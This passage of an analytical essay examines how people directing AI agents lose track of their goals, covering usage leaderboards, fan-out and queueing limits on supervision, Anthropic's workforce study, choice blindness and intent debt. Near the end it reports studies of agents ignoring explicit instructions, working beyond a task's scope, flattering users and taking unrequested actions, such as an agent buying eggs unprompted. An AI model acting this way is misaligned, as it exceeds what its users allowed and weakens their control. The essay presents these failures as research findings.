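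Most of the employees in these reports do not meet the definition of human goal drift. An employee whose manager asks for more tokens is in much the same position as the developer when the gyms' owner asks for a dashboard. The Microsoft engineer knew that nobody needed the prototypes but wanted to keep their job, and would presumably endorse the decision on reflection even if they disliked having to make it.

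The case that the organisation drifted is stronger. It adopted AI to improve its work, and then its managers began to reward use regardless of the result. An organisation can't reflect as a person does, but the people who run it can look at what the measure led to and say whether they wanted it. Treadwell did roughly this at Amazon and said that he didn't. Amazon maintains that KiroRank was never official, which weakens the example somewhat. The company's 80% goal was official, but it required only weekly use and did not reward anyone for using more.

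Meta's goal may never have moved. One long-serving engineer there suspected that the company wanted the usage itself, because records of employees working with agents could help train its next coding model. If so, even the useless sessions might have had some value to Meta. Gergely presents this as the engineer's suspicion, and the reporting contains no other evidence for it.

Workers who came to mistake volume for progress would be the equivalent of Merton's sincere officials. Their goals would have fully drifted, but such workers are hard to find in these accounts. The Amazon employee who had inflated their ranking after a review said that maximising throughput "was the most fun I've had at work". This suggests that gaming the ranking had become rewarding in itself, though the employee still knew it had nothing to do with their duties.

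Some executives come closer to Merton's description. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. He did not explain why half of salary was the right amount, and his company profits when others use more AI. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also defended heavy spending, but he tied it to a result, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive.

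Removing a leaderboard would help distinguish employees who run useless agents only because of the incentive from those who have come to see volume as progress. The first group should stop almost at once, while the second should continue. A spending cap introduced in the same month would spoil the comparison because it would restrain both groups.

None of the reporting says how much of the usage was waste. It relies largely on unnamed employees, often the same few, whose quotes other outlets repeated from the *Financial Times* or The Information. People with a complaint or a good story are also more likely to talk to a journalist. The 60 trillion tokens at Meta went to both useful work and idle agents, in unknown proportions. Engineers there told Gergely that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that any colleague could see this by reading their prompts.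 If so, Meta could randomly sample sessions from across the company and have engineers judge whether anyone had used the results.

### When it makes sense to count usage

The argument for counting AI usage is that people are slow to change how they work. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who was worried by the reports from Amazon but argued that most people will not try something new without an incentive. The median firm in Ramp's data spends about $11 per employee a month on AI, so too little experimentation may well be a bigger problem there than too much.

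Shopify, which runs software for online shops, is the best example of a company where counting AI usage seems to have worked. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when coding agents were less capable and many developers didn't yet know what the agents could do. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asked the heaviest users what they were building, so anyone running agents for show risked having to explain themselves. The company could also cut off a person's access when their spending jumped within a day, which caught runaway agents and exposed some faults in its systems. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The evidence that it worked comes from Thawar's account and Gergely's assessment, with no figures for what the extra use produced.

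The argument for counting AI usage is strongest while people are still learning, because even a task that nobody needs can teach them what the tool does well. It weakens once most of them know, because extra tokens are then a poor guide to extra work, as Agarwal and colleagues found at JetBrains. The form of the target also matters. An employee can meet a goal of weekly use with a single needless prompt, which wastes almost nothing, but a ranking has no upper limit, so two people competing for first place can waste any number of tokens.

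Low use can also be informative. A developer who hasn't opened the tool for a month may lack access or training, or may have found that it doesn't help with their kind of work, and a manager can find out which by asking. This only works if employees lose nothing by having low usage figures. The Microsoft engineer had learned that looking something up in the documentation was ten times faster than asking an agent, which a company adopting agents needs to know. But they asked the agent anyway because they feared being seen as using too little AI, so their usage figures suggested that they found it useful.

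## How many agents one person can direct

A bigger token budget lets an operator start more agents, but it doesn't add hours to direct them. How many agents one person can usefully run depends on how long each works alone and how much attention it then needs. Long before computers, management theorists looked for a similar limit on the span of control, the number of people who report to one manager.

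### Spans of control among people

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that a manager has to deal with the relationships among subordinates as well as with each subordinate. With n subordinates, he counted n direct relationships between the manager and an individual. He added n(n - 1) cross relationships, because he counted A's dealings with B separately from B's dealings with A. Finally, he counted n(2^(n-1) - 1) group relationships, in which the manager deals with one subordinate while at least one other is present. The total is

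n(2^(n-1) + n - 1)

Five subordinates give 5 direct, 20 cross and 75 group relationships, 100 in total. Six give 222, and ten give 5,210. Lyndall Urwick, who popularised the argument, concluded that nobody could directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks.

The count greatly overstates the burden because it includes every possible relationship, however rarely it takes up the manager's time. Most of the possible groups never meet. A single meeting of all five subordinates counts as five relationships, one for each person the manager might mainly be talking to. If the five run separate regional offices, the manager may seldom have to deal with more than the five direct relationships.

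Urwick's condition about interlocking work does apply to agents. Agents that edit the same files can undo each other's changes and leave the operator to sort it out, which doesn't happen when they work on unrelated projects. Five agents working on the same code form 10 pairs that might conflict, and ten agents form 45. Coordination work therefore grows faster than the number of agents, though much more slowly than Graicunas's total.

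Later research found spans far wider than six. Joan Woodward studied about 100 manufacturing firms in south-east England in the 1950s. She found that first-line supervisors had about 48 workers each in mass production, but only about 15 in continuous-process plants such as chemical works. Gary Neilson and Julie Wulf reported in 2012 that chief executives of large American companies had about five direct reports in the mid-1980s and almost ten by the mid-2000s.

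Managers can usually direct more people when those people do similar work, because an answer for one often works for another. Delegation also lets them direct more people, because subordinates who can decide for themselves ask less often. The evidence that training has the same effect is mixed. Peter Blau found in 1968 that government agencies with better-qualified staff tended to have more managers for their size. He suggested that experts have more to tell their managers, and that managers with fewer subordinates have more time to listen.

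People who run agents give very different estimates of how many one person can manage, perhaps because some agents do more similar work than others. Jason Lemkin, chief executive of the software business community SaaStr, has moved 60% of its sales function to agents, according to *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article. Lemkin estimates that each agent takes three to four hours a week to manage, about the same as a human subordinate. At that rate, a person who spent a 40-hour week only managing agents could handle 10 to 13. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, thinks most developers can properly review the work of only a low single-digit number of coding agents. Sales agents mostly repeat one kind of task, whereas each coding agent may be working on a different problem.

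In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed an explanation for how one manager can direct many workers. In his model, workers solve the common problems themselves and pass only the exceptions to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. Suppose each worker passes on four problems a week, and each takes the manager half an hour. Each worker then needs two hours of the manager's time a week, so a manager who works 40 hours can support 20 workers. If better training halves the exceptions, the same manager can support 40.

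This arrangement suits agents well, as long as they recognise the problems they should pass on. An agent that guesses when it should ask also passes on fewer problems, so its operator can run more agents but misses more of what goes wrong. The model also leaves out a decision that matters for human goal drift. An operator has to decide whether a problem is worth solving, but nobody in the model's hierarchy does this because the problems arrive from outside.

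### Fan-out

Roboticists have a measure that takes account of time. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003 that the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy, which they called fan-out, depends on two durations. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls too low. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator must then spend with it. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator is needed for only IT of it, so

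fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to four other agents while it works, which makes the fan-out 5. Osmani reaches the same kind of limit through Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fifth of a job has to go through one processor, extra processors can speed up the job at most fivefold. He compares the operator's judgment to that one processor.

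The basic formula assumes that each agent gets attention at the moment it needs it. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones by one person, added waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 5 minutes of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or needs time to recall what this one was doing. In the simulations, the most harmful waits occurred when a drone needed help and the operator hadn't noticed. Including all the waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

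A serious problem with managing by exception is that handling an exception well takes some knowledge of what happened before it, which an operator who has left an agent alone for an hour may not have. A drone operator can at least look at a map to catch up, but a developer may have to read a long record of a coding agent's commands and changes.

Reading also changes the formula, because an agent that works for longer usually produces more to read, whereas a robot that drives for an hour instead of 20 minutes may need no more attention when it stops. Suppose the operator needs 2 minutes to return to an agent's task and another 15 seconds to review each minute of its work. Interaction time is then 2 + 0.25 × NT.

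| Minutes the agent works alone | Fan-out if it then needs 5 minutes | Fan-out if it then needs 2 + 0.25 × NT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 480 | 97 | 4.9 |

Fan-out in the last column never exceeds 5, however long the agents run. Extending their runs from an hour to a whole day therefore hardly increases the number that one person can direct, unless the person reviews a smaller share of the work. If 3 seconds of review were enough for each minute of work, the ceiling would rise to 21. The number of agents a person can direct thus depends partly on how much of their work the person can safely leave unread.

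### What happens when agents queue

An operator with a fan-out of five may do better running fewer than five agents, because agents don't finish at regular intervals and requests that arrive together have to wait their turn. The simplest queueing model has one person handling requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If that person is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 - ρ) times the average time needed to handle one request. At 80% load, the average wait is 4 times the handling time. At 95% it is 19 times, so requests that take 5 minutes on average to handle wait an average of 95 minutes.

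That model overstates the delay for a small number of agents, because it assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue is. An agent waiting for an answer usually doesn't ask anything else, so ten agents usually have no more than ten requests open. The next table allows for this. As before, an agent works for 20 minutes on average and then needs 5, but both durations vary at random.

| Agents | Share of the operator's time in use | Reviews finished per hour | Average wait before a review (minutes) |
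|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | 6.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 80% | 9.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 99% | 11.9 | 25 |

Going from one agent to five quadruples the finished work. Going from five to ten adds only about a quarter more, and the operator no longer has time to think about anything but the next request.

The wait may do little harm, since an idle agent uses no tokens and the delay matters only if its task is urgent. The danger is that the operator tries to clear the queue by reviewing faster. To keep ten of these agents busy, the operator would have to cut each review from 5 minutes to about 2, even if the agents finished at regular intervals. Some of the work would then be approved without a proper check, which is one way that approval becomes inattentive.

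### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic's staff work under conditions close to these. In a study the company published in October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, usage logs, calendars and internal messages with 17 interviews. In March, agents of all kinds together worked more hours than the company's people for the first time. By August, the agents that individual employees direct were working six hours for every human hour, not counting agents that run entirely on their own. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the ratio in the research organisations was 19 to one.

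The six-to-one ratio compares hours worked, so it doesn't mean that the typical employee has six agents competing for attention. The researchers assumed that people work 40 hours a week, which gives 240 agent hours per person. One and a half agents running day and night would log more than that. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers also included the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. One conversation can therefore log several agent hours in one hour, while the employee may hear only from the main agent.

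The agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Heavy overload could produce this figure. In the queueing example, an operator would have to direct about 20 agents for each to be idle 80% of the time. But a single agent would be idle just as much if its operator went into an 80-minute meeting after every 20 minutes of work. The elapsed time also includes nights. An agent that finishes an hour's task at six in the evening and gets a reply at nine the next morning has been idle for 94% of the session, even if its operator was never overloaded.

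It is also unclear whether the idle time harms the company. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the researchers do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company that tried to reduce the 80% would be asking its staff to answer agents sooner, which would probably take time from their other work.

The reading figures are better evidence that people can't follow everything their agents do. The researchers estimated how long one employee would need to read everything their own agents produced in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

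| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read without sleeping would get through about 40% of the output. The 424 hours represent more than six million words, though many of those were probably never meant for a reader, since coding agents write commands, repeat parts of files and replace their own drafts. However, people read unfamiliar code much more slowly than 250 words a minute if they want to understand it. The marketing figure of 12 hours may be more relevant to ordinary offices. Most of that text is material somebody might need to read, and reading all of it would take nearly a third of a working week.

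Agents also make it hard to decide what to read first. One engineer compared them to children, who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they ask for help with a cut finger. Hochstein connects this to an older problem in automation. A good human colleague can see that someone is busy and judge whether a question can wait, but an agent has little information about what else its operator is doing.

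Employees have responded by building ways to manage the agents, which the researchers call meta-work. This includes writing standing instructions, planning multi-agent runs, and setting up monitoring tools. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. The company's collection of standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

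An automatic classifier produced the meta-work figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries. The figures are shares of sessions, not of working time, and don't show whether the work was worthwhile. An hour spent on a monitoring tool is worthwhile if the tool saves more than an hour of checking. But building one is also easy to enjoy for its own sake, and an operator can spend a whole afternoon improving the supervision of agents whose output nobody needs. Wladawsky-Berger quotes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey that describes people who were "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

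The study offers evidence that this did not damage code quality. The researchers compared agent-written and hand-written code by the same person, in the same month and directory, and found no difference in how often developers deleted or reverted it. The comparison is careful, but it can't rule out harm from overload. An engineer worn out by supervising agents may also write worse code by hand, so developers would delete or revert more of both kinds. Detecting that would require comparing the same engineer's code in months with many agents and months with few.

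All the figures come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the agents it studied and has published no raw data. It also tripled in size within a year. That growth alone creates a need for coordination and may partly explain why the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 study that its engineers are in a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools. Companies whose staff run two or three agents should expect the same problem on a much smaller scale.

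### The "brain fry" survey

BCG's survey covers a wider range of workplaces. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, March 2026) reports the results from 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "AI brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), BCG asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity.

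The 14% is weaker evidence because the question asked whether people had "ever" felt this fatigue and named AI as the cause. A person who had one bad afternoon in the past year could truthfully say yes, as could someone who was exhausted every day. Respondents also had to judge whether AI caused their fatigue, which is hard after a long week when fatigue has several causes.

According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. *AI Brain Fry* reports that workers who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. So the strain seems to come from having to watch and judge what AI produces, and people who hand over dull work and seldom need to check it may well end up less tired.

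People who used up to three AI tools reported that their productivity rose with the number of tools, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. *AI Brain Fry* treats this as a limit of about three simultaneous agents, but the survey counted tools. Someone who uses a search assistant, a chatbot, an image generator and a writing aid may have no agents, while a developer may run ten agents in one tool. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people with disorganised jobs may pick up more tools when they are struggling. Nobody measured respondents' actual output.

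Reports of the error and resignation figures are somewhat confused. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI use is causing brain fry among workers study finds* (2026) reports that people with brain fry made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than other AI users, and had 33% more decision fatigue. Rogelberg reports that 34% of them intended to leave their jobs, against 25% of those without it, a gap of nine percentage points or a relative increase of 36%. *AI Brain Fry* puts the relative increase at 39%, the same as for major errors, which is possible if the two percentages are rounded. It also calls the increase an effect of brain fry, but the survey can show only a correlation. All these figures rely on workers' own reports, and someone who feels exhausted may simply remember more mistakes.

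One respondent, a finance director, described something closer to a loss of direction. After going back and forth with AI to reframe ideas and organise material, the director could no longer tell whether the result "even made sense" and had to leave it until the next day. The director noticed the problem and stopped, as a good operator should, but an operator with five more agents waiting might have accepted the document.

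Marketing staff reported brain fry at nearly twice the rate of sales staff. Bedard thinks this is because quality is more subjective in marketing, so it is harder to know when a piece of work is finished. A salesperson can count deals, but someone polishing a slogan with AI can always ask for another version. If this is right, the number of agents matters less than whether the operator knows clearly what counts as done.

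### Does overload cause goal drift?

The head of a department of 200 people reads almost none of their emails but can still know what the department is for by looking at results, sampling some of the work and hearing about exceptions. Unread output is a problem only if it contains something that would have changed the manager's mind. The 424 hours of reading therefore do not by themselves show that Anthropic's engineers have lost control of their goals.

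Overload would cause goal drift only if operators responded to it by skipping the checks on whether the work still serves its purpose. This is plausible because those checks can take an hour and may give no clear answer, while checking whether a test has passed takes seconds and gives a clear one. The developer at the climbing gyms could see at a glance that her text reminders worked, but to learn whether members were getting their places, she would have had to compare bookings with attendance or phone the gyms. A person with ten requests waiting will probably do the quick checks first. However, none of these studies recorded which checks people dropped when busy, so this step in the argument is still a guess.

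Her example also shows that drift doesn't require overload. She had only three agents, within even the strictest limit, and she accepted the reminders because she had a free moment. Under the fan-out formula, a free moment is unused capacity, and the efficient response is to start another agent. An operator who does this at every gap will stay below the limit on attention but may still finish the day with work they never wanted. A cap on the number of agents could therefore reduce errors from overload but do little to prevent this kind of drift.

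Human organisations usually handle wide spans of control by adding layers of management. Anthropic's staff already do this with agents, using some to triage requests from other agents and some to review their output. In the formula that includes reading time, a reviewing agent that cuts checking from 15 seconds to 3 raises the maximum number of agents one person can direct from 5 to 21. A triage agent can put urgent requests ahead of trivial ones. Most of the questions that reach an operator are about execution, such as which of two libraries to use, and another agent can often answer them as well as the operator could.

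Adding layers of agents has its own drawbacks. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1946 that the management advice of his day recommended both narrow spans and few levels of hierarchy, although narrower spans in an organisation of a given size require more levels. One operator could direct 25 agents with a span of five by putting five lead agents in between, but would then learn about the 25 only through the lead agents' summaries. If the lead agents run on the same model as the others, they may also overlook the same faults. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, says of agents in general that adding more can require more coordination and hide decisions, but that agents can also reduce the load by summarising what has changed.

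Agents also rarely ask whether a task is worth doing, though a human deputy might. An agent works only from its instructions and the material it can open. A reviewing agent that checked the text reminders against the gym developer's request would have approved them, because she had asked for them.

The reviewer could have caught the problem if she had told it about the complaint that morning and asked it to question any work that wouldn't help members get their places. It might then have replied that the reminders would not fix missing reservations, and asked whether to go ahead. So a layer of agents can help protect a goal as well as check details, but the operator first has to state the goal and decide that it outranks whatever they ask for later in the day.

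Some other decisions stay with the operator for the same reason. The operator has to choose how serious a problem must be before agents escalate it. If the threshold is too low, the queue returns, and if it is too high, the operator finds out too late. Operators also have to settle conflicts between goals, such as whether to delay a release to fix a fault that affects 1% of customers. An agent can set out the options, but the answer depends on what the company owes those customers. Finally, they have to decide when to stop, since an agent can nearly always suggest another improvement.

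Agents may take over more of these decisions as they improve. For now, "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to use judgment in choosing goals, according to an Anthropic assessment quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur*. Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy in technical candidates. The company also has 17 engineers for every product manager, a ratio that has been rising. Product managers traditionally decide what is worth building, so the engineers who direct the agents probably now make more of those decisions.

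These decisions don't necessarily multiply with the number of agents. An engineer who has 50 agents translating one codebase into another language has a single purpose, and a layer of reviewing agents can handle most of the rest. The developer at the gyms had three agents and three purposes by mid-morning, and more by the afternoon. For goal drift, the number of separate purposes may be a better measure of an operator's load than the number of agents. An experiment could test this by giving every operator six agents. Half of the operators would use all six on one project, and the other half would use each agent on a different project. The researchers would then apply the endorsement test to the additions each operator accepted.

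## How the operator's intent becomes less clear

Having fewer purposes helps an operator only if each one is clear, and a purpose can become unclear even when one person runs one agent on one task. Suppose a coffee subscription company has 1,000 customers and is losing too many of them. Its manager wants to phone customers who are about to leave, and thinks a dashboard would show him whom to call. He asks an agent to "build a dashboard of how our customers are doing". He doesn't tell the agent that he wants to use the dashboard to decide whom to call, or what counts as losing a customer.

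Last month 40 customers cancelled and another 60 paused their deliveries. Almost nobody who pauses ever comes back, but the manager hasn't noticed this.

### Questions that come up only during the work

If the manager built the dashboard himself in a spreadsheet, he would mark the customers who had left and soon reach the 60 who had paused. He would have to decide whether to count them before he could fill in the column. He might look up the people who paused last year, find that hardly any returned, and realise that he should count paused customers as lost and phone customers as soon as they pause.

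An agent that comes across the same 60 customers can count only the cancellations, report a monthly loss of 4% and finish in ten minutes. Counting the pauses as well would give 10%, but the manager would never learn that there was a question about including them.

Storey (2026) argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that developers who write code by hand gain at least a partial understanding of it. She also argues, without measuring it, that solving a problem well requires developers to move back and forth between their understanding of the problem and their understanding of the system, using each to correct the other, and that this stops when AI builds the system.

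*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) reports that when a coding tool asked programmers about decisions they usually leave to an agent, they slowed down, stated their intent more precisely and inspected choices they might otherwise have skipped. This suggests that the manager may not have to build the spreadsheet himself if someone or something asks him about the pauses.

Working by hand is also an unreliable way to raise good questions. A tired manager may skip the 60 rows, and many of the questions he does notice will be about date formats. An agent that asked him all of them would waste the time it was supposed to save.

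### Choices the operator never made

When a request leaves something open, the agent has to fill the gap with an assumption. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) calls an assumption implicit if the request does not state it, the code acts on it, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. For example, a request to store passwords may not say how to scramble them, so the agent can use an old method that is easy to break or a much safer one.

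Leaving out the paused customers meets all three conditions. The manager also didn't specify whether to include gift subscriptions, include trial customers, count people or revenue, or use calendar months or billing periods. Together with the paused customers, that makes five choices with two options each, so 32 different dashboards would fit his request. If the agent builds one and its report mentions only two of the choices, the manager accepts the other three without having read about them.

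Most defaults do no harm, and an agent may choose better than a manager who has never built a dashboard. A default also doesn't change what the manager wants. But when he sees the 4% three weeks later, he may well think he chose the definition behind it, much as people in the small study by Kim and colleagues misjudged their own share of the requirements.

### When the output becomes the reference point

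The finished dashboard shows the 4% in large green figures, a map of customers by region and a chart of weekly orders, but no names. The manager asks the agent to split the loss rate by region, then to add a target of 3%. By Friday he hasn't phoned anyone, and he is telling a colleague that the project is about monitoring customer losses.

He probably never decided to give up the calls. On Monday his aim was only a rough idea, but the dashboard is now in front of him, so asking how to improve it is easier than asking whether it helps him phone anyone. According to *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), generative AI similarly shifts designers' work towards interpreting and revising what the tool has produced.

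Psychologists have studied an extreme version of this, called choice blindness, in which people receive something they did not choose and defend it as their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

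Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps at the time. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they spotted no more than 27%. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI-written text, which is closer to what operators have to judge. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One rejected a muddled answer about the planet Venus, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

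Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that people notice more than they say (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025). They asked 41 participants to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported just over half of the swaps at once. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped. Participants picked out most of the swaps they had not mentioned, with few false alarms.

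| What people chose between | Swaps | Reported at once | Reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (2005) | 354 | 13% | At most 26% |
| AI-written answers (2026) | 200 | 9% | Not counted per swap |
| Colour photographs (2025) | 328 | 56% | 92% |

The 92% figure may overstate what people noticed at the time, since someone who remembers which picture they preferred and which one appeared can work out afterwards that the pictures were swapped. But participants' pupils widened even at swaps they did not mention, which is hard to explain if they saw nothing wrong.

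These experiments apply only loosely to work with agents. Nobody is deceiving the manager, he can reread his request, and he has more reason to care about the result than someone rating strangers' faces. But the participants had made a definite choice a few seconds earlier, while the manager can compare the dashboard only with a vague aim he had on Monday.

Grassi and colleagues' work may be the better guide to what happens in offices. Nine of the ten people who mentioned no swaps said they had taken the wrong pictures for part of the experiment, and most of those who mentioned only some of them thought they had pressed the wrong key. A manager who finds no names on his dashboard may likewise decide that he asked for the wrong thing.

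Drift requires the person to start wanting a result, not just go along with it. Earlier experiments found that people's liking for the swapped-in option rose within seconds, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. But liking a face slightly more is very different from adopting a new business goal, so this step has the weakest support.

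### Three kinds of debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, where people no longer share an understanding of how the system works, and intent debt, where records of the system's goals, limits and reasons are missing or outdated.

The coffee company could have all three kinds of debt. It has technical debt if the agent copied the same calculation into six files, cognitive debt if nobody at the company can explain where the 4% comes from, and intent debt if no document says that the dashboard exists to help the manager phone people, or why it leaves out pauses.

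Each kind tends to make the others worse. Newcomers can't form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody wrote down, and people who don't understand a system write worse code for it. In a course Storey taught, one student team stalled in week eight because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not recorded the reasons. Many practitioners now describe similar losses of understanding.

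An operator who knows exactly what they want can still build up intent debt by not recording it. Storey (2026) describes doing this in *Cognitive Tours* while building a tool for recording such aims. In one evening of work with AI, she made more than 20 commits and added none of them to the project's records. The next day she ran a check that compares recent changes with the records. The first item it listed was her decision to give each student team a separate site and database, which contradicted an older decision still marked as accepted.

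Storey knew she had done it as a stopgap for her course. But until she wrote the correction some days later, a colleague or an agent new to the project would have read the opposite of what the code did. Conversely, a manager can keep excellent records of an aim he has hardly thought about. The endorsement test depends on records, but they don't make an aim sensible.

### How later agents build on earlier guesses

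Missing records do more damage when another agent takes over. A month after the dashboard, the manager needs to order coffee for the coming year, so he asks a second agent how many of his 1,000 customers will still be there in twelve months. The agent finds the 4% in the existing code, with no note that it was a guess, and calculates

1,000 × 0.96^12 ≈ 613

If pauses count as losses and nobody comes back, the answer is

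1,000 × 0.90^12 ≈ 282

The forecast is more than twice as high as it should be. A third agent then drafts a supply contract for 613 customers. The manager could have reversed the guess in a sentence when it affected only one figure on a dashboard. Now a forecast and a contract depend on it, and each new use makes it look more like his own decision. This is what Storey means when she writes that each generation of AI-assisted development compounds the debt.

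*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides some evidence that mistakes build up in this way. It tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test on the way.

The loss came mainly from mistakes that the agents did not notice and then built on. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so poor code was not the main cause. Telling an agent once that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that information did not.

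A test could catch those errors. A wrong guess about what somebody wanted may last longer, because the forecast still runs without an error when set to 4%. However, one outside correction helped, which suggests that a manager who asks about pauses in the first week could prevent much of what follows.

### Failures by agents and changes in users

Most studies of delegation look at agents that depart from what their users wanted. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest category was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected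 course of the work, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Work outside the scope of the task made up 7.5%.

Reddit users complained over three times as often about agents that took a consequential step without asking as about agents that asked too many questions. This suggests that many users would accept a few more questions, though people who post on Reddit may be unusually annoyed by surprises.

The shares describe complaints, so they don't measure how common each failure is. To estimate that, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the categories. The ranking of failures in the forums was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced each one.

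Participants' memories were also unreliable. Before reading the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much had encountered one, but nobody had thought of it unprompted. Participants expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 categories. The largest, with 261 cases, covers agents that did more than their users thought they had allowed. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another 152 cases, nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people.

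Only one category, growing dependence on the AI for emotional support, judgment or tasks, mainly concerns a change in the user. Of its 54 cases, 49 involved systems with little autonomy, and most of those were about attachment to chatbots. An incident also had to involve a reported failure or harm to be included, so a manager who is pleased with his dashboard would not appear.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions, has a similar gap. It counts an agent's unrequested action as a failure only if the developer visibly objects. The rule is sensible because researchers can't read a developer's mind, but it leaves out every guess by the agent that the developer accepted.

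*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when the user's wishes really change. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks that a program can grade, such as coding problems and database queries, and turns each into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The final task is the same as the original, so the agent's result can be compared with what it produced from one complete request.

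Eight models each fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when given a single request, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes to the requirements. The length of the conversation explained little of this loss. In one comparison, the mean score was 0.78 for a single request, 0.47 for a conversation with changes and 0.73 for an equally long one without them. In a separate test with live tools, restating the final requirements at the end removed the measured gap. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the losses may now be smaller.

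Zhang and colleagues use "intent drift" to mean a failure by the agent. Their simulated user changes requirements on a schedule and always ends up with a definite aim, which real operators often lack. The coffee example shows how the cases differ.

| What happens | Does the agent fail? | Does the manager's aim change? |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the agent to count pauses, and it doesn't | Yes | No |
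| He says nothing about pauses, and the agent leaves them out | Debatable | No |
| He learns about pauses and corrects the definition, but the map still uses the old one | Yes | No, only the definition changes |
| He gives up the phone calls because the dashboard looks finished | No | Yes, and it is probably drift |

The studies of agent failure cover cases in which the agent ignores an instruction or keeps an old definition, so none of them would record the abandoned phone calls.

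### Who decides what to do

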